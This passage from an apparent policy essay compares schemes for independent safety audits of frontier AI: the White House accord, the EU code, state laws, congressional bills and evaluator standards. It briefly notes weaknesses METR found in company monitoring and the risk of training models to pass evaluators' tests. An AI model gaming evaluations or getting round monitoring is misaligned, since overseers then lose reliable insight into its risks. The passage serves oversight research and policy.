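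Even the auditor's task is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, instead describes the companies as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". The second task is much larger, because a control can work as the company intended and still be too weak to stop a dangerous model.

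Nobody has to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. If the auditor finds a problem, the company's own team and directors are responsible for fixing it, but they have no deadline and no duty to delay a release. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but he did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts when an American company breaks a public promise to consumers.

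The accord allows for laws later, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they may end up both hiring the auditors and deciding what the auditors check.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Brundage and colleagues list Meta and the Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed the code by January 2026. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

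Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a company has qualified outside evaluators test its model in addition to doing its own tests. The evaluators must understand the danger they are testing for and know how to test models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The company picks them but has to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. It must give them enough access, information and time. It can't store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

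The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when it looks for a qualified evaluator early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some exception like this is necessary because so few evaluators are available, but a company could offer poor terms, get no applicants, and then be exempt.

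The code gives evaluators stronger rights after a model is released. Companies are to offer a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. A company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy. METR had no comparable right to publish in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol. The drawback is that the public is already using the model by the time these rights apply.

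### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law instead requires each company to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, and it could comply by reporting that it used none.

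But SB 53 could make some of the accord's promises enforceable. A company must follow its own published framework, and it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. So a company that wrote its promise to hire an auditor into its framework would break California law if it never hired one. But it could remove the promise by changing the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

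New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, doesn't require a company to let outsiders test its models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies it covers, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

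### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals would go further, but none is law, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act would license outside experts, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. This description, from August, comes from two supporters, Freedman and Hadfield. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes such organisations. Licensing would settle the accord's question of who qualifies, and the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Someone would still have to decide which risks are acceptable. According to Transformer, Representative Lori Trahan's revised version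 of the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so verifiers could end up relying heavily on what the companies have promised.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The company would then no longer decide alone what to do about a bad finding. An outside evaluator's report would matter much more if an official had to read it before approving the release.

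The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Liability gives a company its own reason to want an accurate audit, since a missed danger could be expensive. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. By late 2026 Anthropic was releasing a new model every few weeks, and at that pace a company could release many models before the measures applied.

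Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which became public in October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Not requiring licences would let new evaluators start work sooner, but it would also let a company hire an evaluator with little experience. Because the court would have to find an imminent risk, an evaluator's warning about a serious but uncertain danger would probably not be enough to stop a release. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

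### Standards that evaluators have proposed

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, is meant as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and AI companies.

Brundage and colleagues describe the main terms of the AEF-1 standard. An evaluator's payment can't depend on the result, and it must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. It chooses its own methods, including how to draw out a model's abilities and what counts as success, so it isn't limited to confirming the company's tests. The standard also covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what its work included and any limits on its access or freedom to publish, so a reader could see that it had only a week with a model or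 needed the company's approval to publish. No regulator enforces AEF-1, however, and a company can turn down an evaluator that insists on it.

Brundage's group, AVERI, is another founding member. He and other former OpenAI staff set it up to develop standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues goes well beyond AEF-1. Several of its many authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI and would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's advice.

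The paper recommends that auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, avoid depending on one client for much of their income and keep audits separate from consulting. Since an auditor may still hope to be hired again, it also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. It doesn't recommend a particular method, since there is little evidence on which works best.

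It would still let companies choose their auditors but make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Auditors would need accreditation and would work under standard contract terms. A nonprofit with government backing would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the collapse of the energy company Enron to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion, much as the engineering colleges re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat.

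The paper addresses access by defining four levels of assurance. At the first level, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely mostly on what the company gives them and can mainly judge a single system. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet possible. An auditor at the fourth could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, fairly soon, for the leading companies.

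If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do. Under this rule, when Anthropic dropped a check from the November assessment, METR could have counted that against the company unless it had a good reason.

The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report. The public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections and the auditor's answers would go on record. The auditor's statement would need to cover every summary the company wrote. Otherwise, the company could still leave out caveats, as the opening summary of the Opus 5.5 system card left out METR's.

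### Who decides under each scheme

In this table, "company" means the scheme lets the AI company decide, "limited" means the company decides within rules, and "evaluator" means the evaluator decides. The table omits the bills because their terms are still changing.

| Decision | White House accord | EU code | California and New York | AEF-1 | Brundage proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Company | Limited: must be qualified, and the company justifies its choice | Company | Company | Limited: accredited auditors on standard terms |
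| Who pays | Company | Company | Company | Limited: fee can't depend on the result | Limited: also no heavy reliance on one client |
| Who sets the questions and methods | Company | Limited: must address the serious risks the code covers | Company | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Who grants access | Company | Limited: must be adequate | Company | Company, with limits made clear | Limited: an unjustified refusal counts against it |
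| Who controls publication | Company | Limited: after release, short delays only | Limited: must report outsiders' role | Company, with limits made clear | Limited: auditor confirms the summary is fair |
| Who must act on findings | Company's own board | Limited: AI Office can enforce the law | Limited: must follow its own framework | Company | Company's own board |

The accord leaves all six decisions with the company. The EU code is strongest on publication and on what happens after a bad finding, because a regulator backs it. The evaluators' own proposals are strongest on methods, which evaluators know best. Every scheme in the table leaves the company with at least some role in choosing and paying the evaluator.

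### Auditors chosen by their clients

The most common objection to hired auditors is that they have a reason to please the client. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, since auditors hired by factories there left out about two-thirds of violations. Disclosure rules are a weak answer because they warn readers about the conflict without removing it.

Changing who pays evaluators would be a stronger solution. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool their money in a common fund for outside assessments, because donations are unpredictable and too small. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. However, the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies being assessed, which would all prefer evaluators who caused little trouble. If independent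 managers ran the fund and assigned the evaluators, the arrangement would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers pay for audits. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it wants an accurate report. But this incentive applies only to losses the insurer would have to cover. It would pay no more for a disaster far above the policy's limit than for one that just reached it, so it has little reason to pay for a search for the worst dangers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the ordinary risks of using AI, and less useful for the deeper uncertainties of developing frontier models.

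### Too few qualified auditors

There are too few auditors to give every company a thorough audit at once. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier models. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, but companies can't hire it. Trump gave reporters a related reason for relying on the companies: the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily.

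Freedman and Hadfield reply that the talent already exists, in groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio and in cybersecurity and audit firms, and that only a system to reward independent work is missing. A rough calculation gives them some support. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 staff-weeks. Repeating that every quarter at all six companies in the accord would take 660 staff-weeks a year, or about 15 people.

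That is far fewer than a few hundred people, but it would be most of Apollo's staff, and METR was examining only one question. An audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose would also cover misuse, other unintended behaviour, security and effects on society. Audits are probably limited more by the number of people who can do all of this than by the total number of auditors.

The paper suggests combining large accounting or security firms with small specialist groups, under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report. It also suggests training academics, who have many of the technical skills and could do audits part-time. Both would take time, and a law requiring audits before the auditors existed would encourage hurried work. The paper therefore recommends regular public estimates of how many good audits the field can supply.

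Auditors might reasonably refuse to evaluate the most dangerous models, even for more money. An AI company whose share price fell after a bad report could sue, and most evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, as long as someone is still liable when an audited model does harm.

### Audits that check paperwork

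A company can have excellent records and a dangerous model, so independence wouldn't help an auditor who looked only at the records. For a similar reason, the committee that reviewed the Shuttle's software checks refused to accept a review of procedures alone. The accord could lead to that kind of review, because an auditor can often judge from documents whether controls are "operating as intended".

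Limited access is part of the cause. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says that independent auditors usually get only the public version of a model and can rarely examine its training data or code. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an evaluator's access determines its whole method. An auditor that can't see much of the model will spend more time on policies and interviews.

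Desai points to an audit now offered by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI products. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. This is better than reviewing documents alone, but AIUC designed its tests for businesses that buy AI agents, not to find out whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. Desai also worries that thorough audits could cost more than smaller developers can afford.

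Checking paperwork has some value. Anthropic's undetected break-ins were failures of process. Nobody was reading the logs, and testing only the model's abilities would not have revealed that. METR found new weaknesses when it tested the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI directly. The best way to audit a control is probably to attack it, which requires people who understand the model and people who understand the company.

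Audits also need to be repeated. Fathom notes that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, after an update or by chance. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and its safeguards, and be downgraded automatically if one of them changes. The accord has no such rule, so a company could keep citing a favourable audit from January 2027 after replacing the model several times.

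### Strict conflict rules and the supply of experts

People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares. A rule that excluded all of them could leave auditors who have no conflicts of interest but are likely to miss problems, which would raise r and lower d in the earlier formula.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for the lead auditor than for the rest of the team. The lead could not directly own shares in the company. Specialists could keep shares if they disclosed them, since shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice. Someone who had recently left the company could work on a narrow technical question in the audit but not lead it. The paper acknowledges that the lead might then be only nominally in charge, while a specialist with a conflict of interest does the real work. It suggests that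 lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial audits.

Limits on income from one client are harder to adapt. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when a single client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor whose only income was equal fees from the six companies in the accord would get 16.7% from each, which is over both limits. To reduce each share to 10%, it would need to earn 40% of its income elsewhere. An auditor with only one frontier client would need to earn 90% elsewhere. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit. A strict limit would favour large accounting and security firms, which have thousands of other clients, over the small specialist groups that know the most about frontier models.
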